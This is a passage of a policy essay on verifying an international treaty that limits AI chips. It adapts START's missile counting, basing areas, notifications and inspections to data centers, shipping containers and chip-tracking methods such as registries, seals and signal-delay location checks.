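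Megaspeed also rented chips to Chinese companies, which could use them over the internet without importing them. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. A treaty that counted chips by location would assign the rented ones to Malaysia or Singapore, but if neither country had joined, nobody would count them.

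Chips can also sit in warehouses, where inspectors who visited only data centers would miss them. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China. The H200 has the same 16-bit rating as the H100, so the stockpile would equal 30 of State A's sites.

A country that had received smuggled chips would have a particular reason not to declare them, because doing so would expose its suppliers to prosecution. The parties could reduce this temptation by agreeing not to use chips declared in the first few months as evidence against anyone. The United States might find that hard to accept, but without such an agreement China would have to either expose its suppliers or submit a false declaration.

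### Serial numbers and seals

Inspectors who have a list of chips need to confirm that the chips they see are the ones on the list. START used unique identifiers to solve this problem for missiles. A chip can carry one serial number on its package and another in its electronics. Many recent chips, including the H100, also hold a private key, a secret number that the chip can use to prove its identity.

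A registry of serial numbers would let inspectors check a sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 H100s registered at a site have gone elsewhere. If inspectors choose 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that is missing. They should also choose chips in the building and look them up in the registry, because a sample drawn from the registry will never include an undeclared chip.

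Inspectors would need to check more than the outside of a server. On December 8, 2026, US prosecutors unsealed new charges in a case over about $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips. The alleged methods included using replica servers to deceive an inspection (Second Order by TKN, *Prosecutors allege $2.5 billion of servers. The loss is unbooked*, 2026). One of the accused is a Chinese electronics executive, according to Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). The charges are unproven, but the method is plausible and the fix is simple. Inspectors could have the server switched on and send the chip a challenge that it can answer only by using its private key.

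Between visits, seals and cameras can show whether anyone has opened a rack. Seals do not stop tampering, so they work only if a broken one has consequences. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 how long each of these measures would take to put in place, and rated them all highly feasible.

| Measure | Purpose | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of owners and locations | Record every sale and move | Less than 1 year |
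| Inspection of chip numbers and identities | Compare the registry with the building | Less than 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of data center perimeters and exits | Detect chips going in or out | Less than 2 years |
| Tamper-evident chips, with seals or special packaging | Show that someone has opened or altered the hardware | 1 to 5 years |
| Location checks by signal delay | Confirm remotely roughly where a chip is | 2 to 4 years |

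These estimates assume strong political support, which does not yet exist. Even so, measures that depend on people and paperwork could start long before those that need secure hardware.

### Measuring a chip's distance

A remote location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with its private key. A signal travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond through optical fiber, so an answer that returns within five milliseconds must have come from a chip no more than 500 kilometers away. If the server is in Singapore, a nearby chip could pass this test, but a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would fail because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. An owner can delay an answer to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot speed up the signal to make it seem closer.

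*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a proposal from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concluded that the method could be implemented on chips with software alone in the near future, at an estimated cost of under $1 million. By May 2026, developers had demonstrated it on Nvidia H100s, according to Dorsey (2026) in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*.

CSET compared signal delay with physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, satellite positioning and methods that infer a chip's location from the networks around it. The researchers found that only physical inspections and signal delay were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and Tavenner reported that physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay. The researchers still wanted inspections to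 be used to follow up suspicious results.

Those findings concern export controls, where the main concern is whether a chip has entered a forbidden country. Verifying a compute treaty would mean checking whether 20,000 chips are in a particular building. Round-trip times to two buildings 30 kilometers apart differ by only 0.3 milliseconds, and ordinary network equipment can cause a delay of that size. State A could therefore move registered chips from a declared site to a nearby hidden one and still pass the test. The method also cannot locate chips that are switched off or disconnected, such as those in the Hong Kong warehouses.

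A state is also a more capable opponent than a smuggler. If State A extracted the private keys from its chips, it could load the keys onto other devices at a declared site, and those devices could respond in place of the chips. Scher and Thiergart think that existing chips are probably not secure against this and that more secure ones would take at least two years to develop. In a treaty, signal delay therefore could not replace inspections, but it would be a useful supplement, especially for catching chips that had left the country.

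### The Chip Security Act and industry practice

In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require such checks. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. As of early December 2026, the bill was not law, and legislators were negotiating whether to include it in the annual defense bill.

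Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that periodic audits at the buyer's site would satisfy the bill without any location signal, and that the bill does not require them to be random or at short notice. A company that knew the date could bring borrowed chips into the building or take forbidden ones out. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted text supports the criticism. The bill also covers only chips in foreign countries, so even full enforcement would give a treaty partner no information about chips inside the United States.

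The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

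Careful tracking has so far been mostly manual. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes employees who watched a production run at the fab, followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Both methods work better for a few suspicious shipments than for millions of chips a year.

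### A gate at the data center

Because so many companies handle a chip between the packaging plant and its destination, Scher and Thiergart propose a second checkpoint at the data center. They cite START's rules for continuous monitoring as the precedent. Everything entering or leaving would pass through gates that both the operator and foreign inspectors watched. They think existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough if inspectors could share control of them. Inspectors could also install cameras aimed at the racks to see whether anyone added, removed or altered chips.

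The Votkinsk rules would need one major change for data centers. Several chips fit in a backpack, so monitors would have to check people and parcels as well as large vehicles, or rely on seals and cameras at the racks to show that chips had been removed. Stealing a few chips would matter little, but moving 20,000 would take many trips or a truck, which the monitors could search.

Resident inspection becomes expensive when chips are spread across many sites. Posting 30 inspectors at each of State A's 50 sites would require 1,500 people. If each post cost as much to run as the one at Votkinsk, $10 million to $20 million a year, all 50 would cost $500 million to $1 billion a year in 1990 dollars, and more than twice that in today's money. That expense is not absurd for sites whose chips would have cost about $31 billion at 2025 prices, but it would rise with every additional site. Remote cameras,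 a few guards and surprise visits would be much cheaper, and would probably suffice for fixed sites if inspectors had reliable serial numbers.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a newer work by Harack, Trager and colleagues, considers how to verify rules on what data centers compute, at small sites as well as large ones. It judges that such rules can't be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. Counting the chips is easier and need not wait for that effort.

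Neither gate would reveal an undeclared data center. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for hidden chips as a separate task and proposes using whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. These methods need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the hidden site and how loyal those people are.

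### Cost, trade secrets and back doors

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* rejects tracking altogether. It argues that real-time tracking is infeasible at scale, and that a chip's location means little unless we know who is using it. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company's customers or an intermediary with ties to China. CSET's simulations and the working demonstration address much of the first objection. The second is serious for export controls, but verifying a treaty that limited only the number of chips in each country would not require knowing who was using them.

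Chip makers have a stronger case on trade secrets. Inspectors inside a leading fab could learn about production methods that are worth a great deal to competitors. Monitors at a packaging plant's shipping dock would see much less. The Americans at Votkinsk likewise stayed outside the factory. But the monitors' records would still show how many chips each customer had bought. An international body could hold the full list and tell governments only the national totals and any discrepancies, although a government that feared attack would still worry about a leak.

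Security features in the chips raise a different fear, that they could contain back doors. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any. Chinese officials would likewise suspect an American location check, and American officials would suspect one designed by Huawei. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features built into chips.

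Scher and Thiergart suggest putting a separate, simpler processor beside each AI chip, inside a case that would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Both sides could examine the design, and technicians could fit it to existing chips. Developing it might take one to two years, and manufacturing and installing it another year. But the technicians would need access to every chip, so they could fit the device only to chips that inspectors had already found or owners had chosen to declare.

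## Setting where missiles and chips may be kept

Counting missiles at the factory gives treaty partners a total, but they also need to know where to look for the missiles afterwards. START therefore required each mobile launcher to have a declared base small enough for satellites and inspectors to check, within a region large enough for the launcher to hide in. A treaty on dispersed compute would also need rules on location, but most AI chips are in fixed buildings rather than on vehicles that can disperse when a war begins.

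### A small base inside a large area

Article VI of START, in the US State Department's text, defined two kinds of area for road-mobile launchers. The smaller, called a restricted area, was a home base of at most 5 square kilometers with no more than ten deployed launchers, all for the same type of missile. It had to lie inside a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometers, slightly smaller than Greece. Crews could train with launchers anywhere in the deployment area, but launchers could leave it only to move to another declared facility or to disperse in a crisis.

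START also required that the buildings in a restricted area have room for no more launchers than the owner had declared there. Suppose a country declares nine launchers at a base with nine garages, each big enough for one. A satellite photograph of the closed garages shows no launchers, but an analyst knows that at most nine are inside. If the base had 15 garages, the country could hide six extra launchers in them.

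Each deployment area could contain only one missile base, though a base could have several restricted areas. According to the official American commentary reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, neither side planned to put two bases in one area. The rule was the simplest way to avoid arguments about which base a launcher belonged to, since even a launcher photographed by satellite 150 kilometers from the nearest garage could belong to only one base.

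*The U.S. Nuclear War Plan*, a 2001 study from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, drew on Russia's START declaration of July 2000, which listed 360 SS-25s in 40 restricted areas belonging to ten bases. The largest restricted area took up less than a tenth of the 5 square kilometers allowed. Ten deployment areas of the maximum size would have covered 1.25 million square kilometers, about 7 percent of Russia. An unannounced launcher in the other 93 percent would have been a violation, no matter how many launchers Russia had elsewhere. The area rule thus restored some of the advantage of a ban, under which one photograph can prove cheating.

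### Rail garrisons

START set no deployment areas for missile trains, which could use the whole national rail network, but it regulated their home bases, called rail garrisons, more closely. Each side could have up to seven garrisons, each with at most five parking sites and one train per site. A garrison could have two entrances, with no more than two tracks through each, and all its track had to be within 20 kilometers of an entrance. Anyone counting the trains entering or leaving a garrison therefore had at most four tracks to watch.

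*The ICBM Basing Question* (Hobson, 1991) describes the American plan to park 25 MX trains at seven air bases, which would have used every garrison allowed. Soviet trains carried three SS-24s each. Seven garrisons with five such trains each would have held 105 missiles with 1,050 warheads, just under START's limit of 1,100 warheads on mobile missiles.

Trains carrying the same type of missile had to have the same arrangement of cars so that satellites could recognize them more easily. There were some exceptions for trains on the move. If a state closed a garrison, it could not leave railcars there that looked like missile cars from above.

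### Keeping spare missiles at a distance

START also required spare missiles to be kept away from launchers. Factories, repair plants and storage sites for a type of missile had to be at least 100 kilometers from any silo base, rail garrison or deployment area for that type. Test ranges had to be at least as far from deployment areas and bases, because the ranges could lawfully hold missiles that might serve as reloads.

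At 45 kilometers per hour, a launcher would take more than two hours to reach a store 100 kilometers away, mostly on open roads. START banned reloading a mobile launcher in under four hours. According to the commentary, the low limits on spare missiles at bases would have lost much of their value without the 100-kilometer distance rule. A state could have kept the two spares the treaty allowed at the base and 50 more just outside the fence.

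The negotiators made exceptions for existing facilities. Two Soviet storage sites, at Khrizolitovyy and Surovatikha, could stay within 100 kilometers of deployment areas for the same type of missile. Plesetsk could keep a training facility near its test range, although the rule was meant to separate the launchers at training facilities from the missiles at test ranges.

### What the owner could still hide

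START's ban on concealment from satellites did not apply at ICBM bases or in deployment areas. Article IX also exempted shelters that protected weapons from the weather. A crew on exercise could lawfully park under trees or camouflage nets. The other side would know that nine launchers were based at a certain site and operated in a certain region, but would have no right to know where any one of them was at a given time.

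This is how START allowed missiles to be counted without making them easy to target. The exemption made cheating harder to detect, because an illegal launcher under a net in a deployment area would look the same as a legal one. The United States relied on the factory count, serial numbers and visits to bases to make such a launcher hard to obtain and support.

Article V of START allowed ICBMs only in silos, on road-mobile launchers or on trains. According to the commentary, this ruled out moving a missile in its canister among vertical holes. Hobson had considered a system of this kind, similar to the MX shelter scheme, with 2,500 holes for a few hundred warheads. He thought it was one of the more promising ways to protect missiles, if it proved feasible, because the defender would need no warning. But the treaty's garage rule depended on the number of hiding places matching the number of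 launchers, and thousands of mostly empty holes would have made the number of missiles very hard to check.

### How many warheads one deployment area could absorb

An attacker who does not know where the launchers are has to bombard the whole area in which they might be. The number of warheads this takes depends mainly on the lethal radius, the distance at which an explosion wrecks a launcher. Hobson estimates that an SS-25 launcher could withstand a blast pressure of between 2 and 5 pounds per square inch. At 5 pounds, the figure Hobson also uses for missile trains, a half-megaton explosion would destroy vehicles along about 10 kilometers of track, which gives a radius of 5 kilometers. One warhead would therefore cover

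π × 5² = 78.5 square kilometers,

and a full deployment area would take

125,000 ÷ 78.5 = about 1,600 warheads.

Other assumptions change the result considerably. Hobson's middle estimate for the SS-25 launcher, 3.5 pounds per square inch, gives a radius of 7.1 kilometers. *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* uses a much smaller warhead of 100 kilotons.

| Warhead and target | Lethal radius (kilometers) | Area covered by one warhead (square kilometers) | Warheads for a full deployment area |
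|---|---|---|---|
| 500 kilotons, SS-25 launcher of middling strength | 7.1 | 158 | about 790 |
| 500 kilotons, launcher as strong as a missile train | 5.0 | 79 | about 1,600 |
| 100 kilotons, SS-25 launcher | 2.9 | 26 | about 4,800 |

These are minimum figures, because the circles must overlap to avoid gaps and some warheads fail to arrive. START allowed each side 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles. At 1,600 per area, the entire American allowance would have covered only three full-size deployment areas, and Russia had ten bases, each with its own area. An average base had 36 launchers with one warhead each, so the attacker would have used about 44 warheads for each warhead destroyed.

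An attack on launchers that had not dispersed would have taken far fewer warheads. *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* simulated an American strike that used the coordinates in Russia's START declaration. It assigned two 100-kiloton warheads to each of the 40 restricted areas and ten main bases. Those 100 warheads would have been enough to destroy most of the 360 missiles if none had dispersed. The study did not target dispersed launchers, partly because hitting them with ballistic missiles seemed problematic. The trains were even more exposed, since five warheads would have been enough for all three Russian rail garrisons, where 36 missiles carried 360 warheads.

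The 125,000 square kilometers protected a launcher only if it had time to drive out into them. Hobson calculated how many warheads an attacker would use for each SS-25 destroyed, assuming 500 missiles in scattered garrisons and half-megaton attacking warheads. The result was 0.2 for launchers in their garages or up to ten minutes' drive away, 1.5 after half an hour of driving, and 4.8 after an hour. A circle of 125,000 square kilometers has a radius of 200 kilometers, so a launcher would take more than four hours to drive from the center to the edge. Trains also needed about four hours to become poor targets.

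START's declarations therefore helped a potential attacker by revealing where the launchers would be if an attack came without warning. But Hobson's paper, from the year the treaty was signed, already described the nine garages in a typical SS-25 garrison and the distance between them. The United States could already see the garages by satellite, so the declarations added little to what it knew.

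### A data center has nowhere to go

When State A declares a data center, it reveals where the chips will be in wartime as well as in peacetime. No deployment area surrounds the building, and a warning of attack gives the owner time to save its staff and data, but hardly enough time to move 20,000 chips. The data center is more like a silo than a mobile launcher, but much easier to damage than a silo.

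State A can protect fixed sites in three main ways: having more of them, keeping spare capacity, or hardening the buildings. None works as well as mobility does for a missile. If wrecking a site takes four conventional missiles, wrecking State A's 50 sites would take 200. Splitting the same chips among 200 sites might raise that to 800, if the smaller sites were as hard to wreck. The number of missiles needed grows only in proportion to the number of sites, and each site needs its own power supply, guards and inspections.

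State A can keep spare capacity by running its essential work on fewer chips than it owns, so that the work can continue if some are lost. It can also keep empty halls with power and cooling, ready for chips that survive an attack elsewhere. A limit on chips would not count those halls, but START's garage rule would forbid them because they are extra hiding places. A compute treaty could reasonably permit a few if State A declared them and let inspectors check at short notice that they were empty.

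Hardening helps most when the whole system is underground, but a data center's power lines and cooling equipment are difficult to bury. An attacker can stop the computing by destroying a substation, though the chips might survive for State A to use later. A treaty that permitted underground data centers would also have to guarantee inspectors access, since satellite images would show little.

### Containers need somewhere to plug in

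A shipping container of chips seems closer to a mobile missile, because a truck can take it to an undeclared address. But a parked missile launcher needs little from its surroundings, while running chips need constant electricity and cooling, and a fast fiber connection if they are to work with chips elsewhere.

Suppose a container holds 11 of the GB200 racks described earlier, which equal about 2,000 reference-chip units and draw about 1.3 megawatts. Ten such containers would match the computing capacity of one of State A's sites and draw about 13 megawatts. Diesel generators burn roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so powering the containers would take nearly 80,000 liters a day. Two or three tanker trucks would have to deliver the fuel each day, and an enemy could follow them to the containers.

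A container can run on generators for a while, or sit switched off in a forest with its chips intact but idle. For steady use it has to connect to the grid, and only some places can supply a megawatt or more. Containers are therefore more like missile trains, which can travel far but only on track, and the rail garrison is the better model for a rule. A treaty could limit the number of connection points at containers' declared depots, as START limited parking sites to the number of trains, rather than limit the land where containers may park.

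### Finding large sites without a declaration

A list of addresses endangers State A only if it contains information a rival lacks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes what governments can learn without any cooperation. Commercial satellites that resolve details smaller than a meter can show cooling units and deliveries of equipment, and infrared sensors can pick up waste heat. Records of electricity use can reveal a large load, from which analysts can roughly estimate computing capacity. Where planning records are public, permits for buildings, grid connections and backup generators often give the address and the expected power before construction is finished.

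The same paper lists ways to avoid detection. A state could put a data center underground, pump its heat into a large body of water, or build it inside a power plant, where heavy electrical equipment looks normal. It could also spread the chips over many smaller sites, which are harder to find.

Ordinary commercial sites of 20,000 units are probably no secret to a major power, so State A would lose little by declaring them. It would lose much more by declaring sites of 1,000 units or a container's position. Its treaty partners would most want these small sites declared, because satellites are least able to count them. A rival may know a building's address without knowing that the armed forces use it, and a declaration that listed the owner or the number of chips could reveal which buildings mattered most.

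### When reassurance also exposes

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have proposed that this kind of conflict explains why arms control is so rare. A state will limit its weapons only if it can check that its rival is doing the same, but the access it needs for the check may also show it how to attack the rival more effectively. If the least access that would reassure one side is more than the other can safely give, they will not reach an agreement, even if both would prefer to have fewer weapons.

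START's area rules worked because knowing a launcher's home was enough to count it but not enough to hit it once it had left. Harack and colleagues give Iraq as a contrary example. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that they would learn about the organization that protected his regime, and that foreign powers would use the information to attack it. They argue that the conflict between inspection and security is worst when the information is sensitive and inspectors learn more than they need. It disappears if the other side's intelligence agencies already know everything an inspection would reveal.

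*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI data centers. Data centers are large enough to observe, but one cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. Monitors who counted its chips could also learn which sites support national security and where a country's computing system has bottlenecks. Daley adds that reports that look harmless alone can be revealing together. For example, outage records compared with power use and satellite images might show how reliable a country's computers would be in a crisis. A rival could also store the reports until it had better tools to analyze them.

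Daley also describes a feedback loop that can develop when a state that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves its partner less certain that it is complying. The partner's domestic critics use the uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the first state's fear. Daley is writing about an agreement on training runs, where monitors might need to examine the work itself. If an agreement instead limited the number of chips in each place, inspectors could do most of the counting without learning what the chips were for. But they would still need to know where the chips were. Harack and colleagues expect that armed forces would refuse to let a rival know the locations of all their chips, and point out that this information could also help someone plan a cyberattack, even in peacetime.

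START's attempt to keep base coordinates secret is a discouraging precedent. The Soviet Union did not want its coordinates made public, although the United States did not normally classify its own. The two countries put the coordinates in a separate agreement and promised not to publish them. Ten years after the treaty was signed, *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* printed maps of Russian garrisons based on treaty data. The study found that the coordinates were rounded to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude. It also found that the parking areas at one rail garrison were several hundred meters from their declared positions, an error that anyone with a satellite photograph could correct.

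### Ways to disclose less

Rounding a building's coordinates does little to protect it, but delayed reporting could protect things that move. If State A moved its containers every week and reported their positions a month later, its partners could check the report against satellite photographs taken at the time. An attacker who saw the report would learn only where the containers had been. Delayed reporting would not protect a fixed data center, because its position would be the same a month later.

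A sealed list would suit fixed sites better. For each site, State A would record the address and the number of units, add a long random number, and use a standard mathematical function to turn the entry into a short code. Nobody could work out the address from the code, and State A could not change the address later without producing a different code. State A would give its partners the 50 codes and keep the entries to itself.

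If a partner then found a suspicious building by satellite, it could ask State A for the matching entry and check it against the code. If State A could not produce a matching entry, the site was undeclared. The partner could also open a few entries at random and inspect those sites. If five of the 50 entries were false, opening five would give the partner about a 42 percent chance of finding at least one. Each opening would reveal an address, so opening five a year would reveal the whole list in ten years. That might be acceptable for buildings that would be obsolete by then. Neither a sealed list nor an open one would reveal an undeclared site that nobody had noticed.

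Neutral inspectors could visit more sites without giving a rival the addresses. State A would have to accept the risk of a leak, as with an international list of chips, and its rival would have to trust the inspectors' reports without seeing the evidence. For the most sensitive technical disputes, Daley suggests a panel that both sides trust. The panel would protect its methods but publish its conclusions and the remaining uncertainty. Daley also wants the inspected state to be able to audit what monitors collected and kept, but concedes that nobody has shown this would work against a determined government.

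Harack and colleagues describe a more ambitious option, special hardware that would let a verifier monitor chips closely without being able to locate them accurately. If it worked, State A could prove that a group of chips existed and was being used within the rules without revealing which building held them. This would come closest to START's arrangement for a launcher in the field. But it would conflict with the signal-delay checks meant to show where a chip is, and inspectors could no longer confirm in person that the hardware worked as claimed. A treaty might allow it for a small military reserve, but probably not for most of a country's chips.

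Their list of good practices includes a less burdensome measure, keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Inspectors at a data center inside an air base would see the base too. If State A put the same chips in a separate building outside the fence, it could admit inspectors without showing them anything else.

### An area rule for State A

The following rule adapts START's areas to State A's limit of 1,000,000 units. All the numbers are illustrative.

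1. State A keeps at least 900,000 units at fixed, declared sites of 20,000 units each, all on its own territory. It may disclose the addresses through a sealed list.
2. It may keep up to 100,000 units in 50 containers, each of which counts as 2,000 units whatever is inside.
3. The containers belong to five depots, with no more than ten at each. A depot covers at most 1 square kilometer and has connection points for no more than ten containers.
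4. Each depot lies in its own operating area of at most 10,000 square kilometers, a little smaller than Lebanon. The areas may not overlap.
5. Inside an operating area, State A may hide its containers and prepare up to 40 other connection points without revealing them. A container found outside the areas without notice is a violation.

The operating areas can be much smaller than START's because an attacker would probably use conventional missiles rather than nuclear ones. A conventional missile that destroys everything within 50 meters covers less than a hundredth of a square kilometer, so nobody could bombard an entire area of 10,000 square kilometers with them. Even with half-megaton nuclear warheads, each with a lethal radius of 5 kilometers, covering one area would take about 127 warheads.

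A sensible attacker would instead look for the connection points. If it found all 40 in an area but could not tell which ten were in use, it would need 40 missiles, one per point, to be sure of destroying the containers. Destroying all 100,000 mobile units would take 200 missiles, compared with 20 for the same number of units in five fixed sites, if each site took four. To gain this advantage, State A would have to build 200 connection points in the field, with four times the electrical capacity that its containers could use at once. It would lose the advantage if the attacker struck while the containers were in their depots, or could detect which points were giving off heat.

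The rule omits START's requirement that spares be kept 100 kilometers from launchers, because spare chips already count toward the limit under the counting rule suggested earlier. Companies also ordinarily store spare chips near the data centers that use them.

State A's main concession is keeping 90 percent of its compute in fixed buildings. A rival with good satellites will probably find most of them even if the list is sealed. State A also gives up the right to put small groups of chips wherever it likes, including at secret military bases. The rule would give only modest protection to a state that expects a surprise attack on its main data centers, enough to keep some important models running but not to continue a large training program.

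State A's partners give up knowing where a tenth of its chips are on any given day. Because State A is allowed to hide its containers, it could keep a few illegal ones among the legal ones, and inspectors could not tell them apart by satellite. Five extra containers would put State A 1 percent over its limit. Inspectors would have a fair chance of catching them only if State A had to return its containers to the depots periodically for a count.

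## Checking movements and allowing dispersal in a crisis

START required states with mobile missiles to return launchers to their bases when inspectors came to count them. It also let a state that feared attack send all its launchers into hiding, stop reporting on them and turn inspectors away. Few states would have accepted regular recalls without this exception, because launchers gathered at their bases are easy to destroy. A treaty on dispersed compute would need a similar balance between inspection and dispersal, although State A could not move most of its chips into hiding.

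### Routine movements and relocations

If a Soviet crew took a road-mobile launcher from its base into the forest for a week of training, START classed the trip as a routine movement. As FAS explains, a routine movement had to be for training, maintenance or testing, and had to end at the restricted area where it began. The launcher had to stay inside the deployment area and could visit no other declared facility except its base's maintenance facility. The Soviet Union did not have to report trips that met these conditions, and it could have any number of road-mobile launchers out on them at once.

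The rules for missile trains were stricter because trains could use the whole rail network. At most half of the rail-mobile launchers could be on routine movements at once. The owner had to announce each departure a day ahead and each return within a day.

If the army transferred the road-mobile launcher to another base 1,500 kilometers away, this one-way trip between declared facilities would have counted as a relocation. Under Article VI, in the US State Department's text, the launcher could leave its deployment area but had to reach its destination within 25 days. No more than 15 percent of the road-mobile launchers, or five if that was more, could be away from their restricted areas for relocation at once. For the 288 launchers the Soviet Union had in September 1990, that limit works out to 43.

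The US State Department's *Protocol on Notifications* required the owner to report a relocation at least 24 hours before it began, giving the number of launchers, their origin and destination, and the date. Within 48 hours of their arrival, the owner had to send the missiles' serial numbers. It also had to say where each road-mobile launcher had been at least once every four days while outside the deployment area.

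The owner sent these positions only after the trip was over, the kind of delayed reporting that would also suit State A's containers.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*, the notifications helped each side understand what its satellites detected and prepare for inspections. A launcher on a highway far outside its deployment area was legal if its owner had announced a relocation. Without an announcement, the movement was either a violation or the start of a crisis dispersal, which the owner could lawfully report up to 18 hours after it began.

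The messages went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two countries had agreed in 1987 to set up. The centers were in continuous contact, and the one that received a message had to acknowledge it within an hour. All times were in Greenwich Mean Time.

The two sides also agreed in 1994 to keep notices of relocations and dispersals from the public for three months after the activity ended, according to the US State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002). The country that had sent a notice could extend that period. Neither side could publish geographic coordinates, missile serial numbers or requests for displays without further agreement.

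START also allowed two kinds of dispersal, one for exercises and one for crises. The table compares the rules for all four kinds of movement by road-mobile launchers.

| Movement | Where launchers could go | Limits | Notice | Special checks afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine movement | Within the deployment area | None on number or time | None | None |
| Relocation | To another declared facility | 15 percent of launchers or five, whichever was greater; 25 days | At least 24 hours before departure and within 48 hours of arrival | Serial numbers and past positions |
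| Exercise dispersal | Within the deployment area | Two in two calendar years; 30 days each | Within 18 hours of the start and 8 hours of the end | Inspections at up to 40 percent of the bases involved |
| Operational dispersal | Outside the deployment area if necessary | None on number or time | Within 18 hours of the start, and again at the end | Updated data and two extra displays |

### Displays for satellites

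A cooperative display let a country count another's launchers by satellite, without sending inspectors. If the United States asked to see three restricted areas at one Soviet base, each with nine launchers, the crews had 12 hours to open the garage roofs and park the launchers beside the garages or halfway out of them, without camouflage. The launchers had to stay there until 18 hours after the request, which gave satellites at least six hours to photograph them.

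Each request could cover only one base and no more than 10 percent of the deployed road-mobile launchers. The three restricted areas in this example held 27 of the 288 launchers, just within the limit of 28. A country could make seven requests a year, with no more than two for the same base. The same seven requests also had to cover missile trains and bombers. If a country used all seven on road-mobile launchers, it could see at most 70 percent of the deployed road-mobile launchers in a year.

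The crews had to display only the launchers that were in the restricted area. If six of the nine were out training, the satellite would photograph three, which would not indicate a violation. A tenth launcher would reveal a violation, but the owner had 12 hours to drive it into the forest. Displays were therefore a weak way to find extra launchers, but they made it awkward to keep one at a base, since the crew would have to move it at every request, perhaps in view of a satellite.

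### Inspecting a base

Inspections were a stronger check because the launchers had to return to base. A data-update inspection tested whether a base held the numbers and types of weapons that its owner had last declared. According to the U.S. State Department, the inspecting country gave at least 16 hours' notice of its team's arrival in the host country, and the team named the base between four and 24 hours after the planned arrival time. The host therefore knew for at least 20 hours that inspectors were coming but not where they would go.

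According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, no launcher could leave the base's restricted areas starting one hour after the inspection team named the base. Within 24 hours, all the base's road-mobile launchers had to return to those areas, except those that were at the maintenance facility, relocating or unable to return for reasons beyond the host's control. If a launcher had broken down in the forest, the host had to give its coordinates or take inspectors to see it.

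The team leader then chose one restricted area to inspect, along with the maintenance facility. The host had to drive the inspectors there within five hours, or eight if the area was 100 kilometers or more from the maintenance facility. The team, of up to ten people, had 24 hours for the inspection, plus eight more if the escort agreed. They counted the launchers and read the missiles' serial numbers.

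Because the team chose the restricted area so late, the owner had to prepare every restricted area for inspection. Russia's ten bases had an average of four restricted areas each in 2000. At a base with four, an extra launcher in one of them would have had a one-in-four chance of being in the area inspectors chose. The owner would more likely have left it in the forest, but satellites had a better chance of noticing it there while most of the legal launchers were at their bases.

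Each side could make 15 of these inspections a year, less one for each visit to a suspect factory, and no more than two at one facility. It could also inspect ten individual missiles a year to check that each carried no more warheads than the treaty attributed to it. Before the yearly quotas began, the two sides could check one another's opening declarations through baseline inspections, held between 45 and 165 days after the treaty took effect. During these, inspectors could enter every restricted area at a base.

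### Exercises and the count afterward

Crews need to practice leaving their bases together, but a large exercise would also give a state a chance to mix hidden launchers with legal ones. START therefore allowed exercise dispersals but limited their number and length. During an exercise, the other side could not inspect the bases involved or request displays there. Once inspectors had named a base, no exercise could begin there until they had finished, so a state could not use an exercise to escape an inspection.

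When the exercise ended, the launchers had to be back in their restricted areas. Within eight hours, the owner had to report how many were missing from each area. For each missing launcher, it had to explain the absence and give the launcher's location, unless it was going to take inspectors there.

The other side could then pick up to 40 percent of the bases at random and count the launchers. If all ten SS-25 bases had taken part, inspectors could have visited four. They would have had a 40 percent chance of finding an extra launcher if only one base had one, and an 83 percent chance of finding at least one if three bases did. These inspections did not count toward the yearly limit of 15.

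### Operational dispersals

Article XIV allowed a state in a real crisis to send out all its mobile launchers, missile submarines and bombers, as often and for as long as it liked. It had to announce the dispersal within 18 hours of starting it and give its reasons. It could then suspend inspections, displays, most notifications and the weapons destruction that the treaty required.

A country that dispersed its missiles still had to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, and the ban on interfering with satellites remained in force. Article XIV did not mention the resident monitors at missile plants, whom the treaty treated separately from inspectors, so they could apparently have continued to count new missiles as they left Votkinsk.

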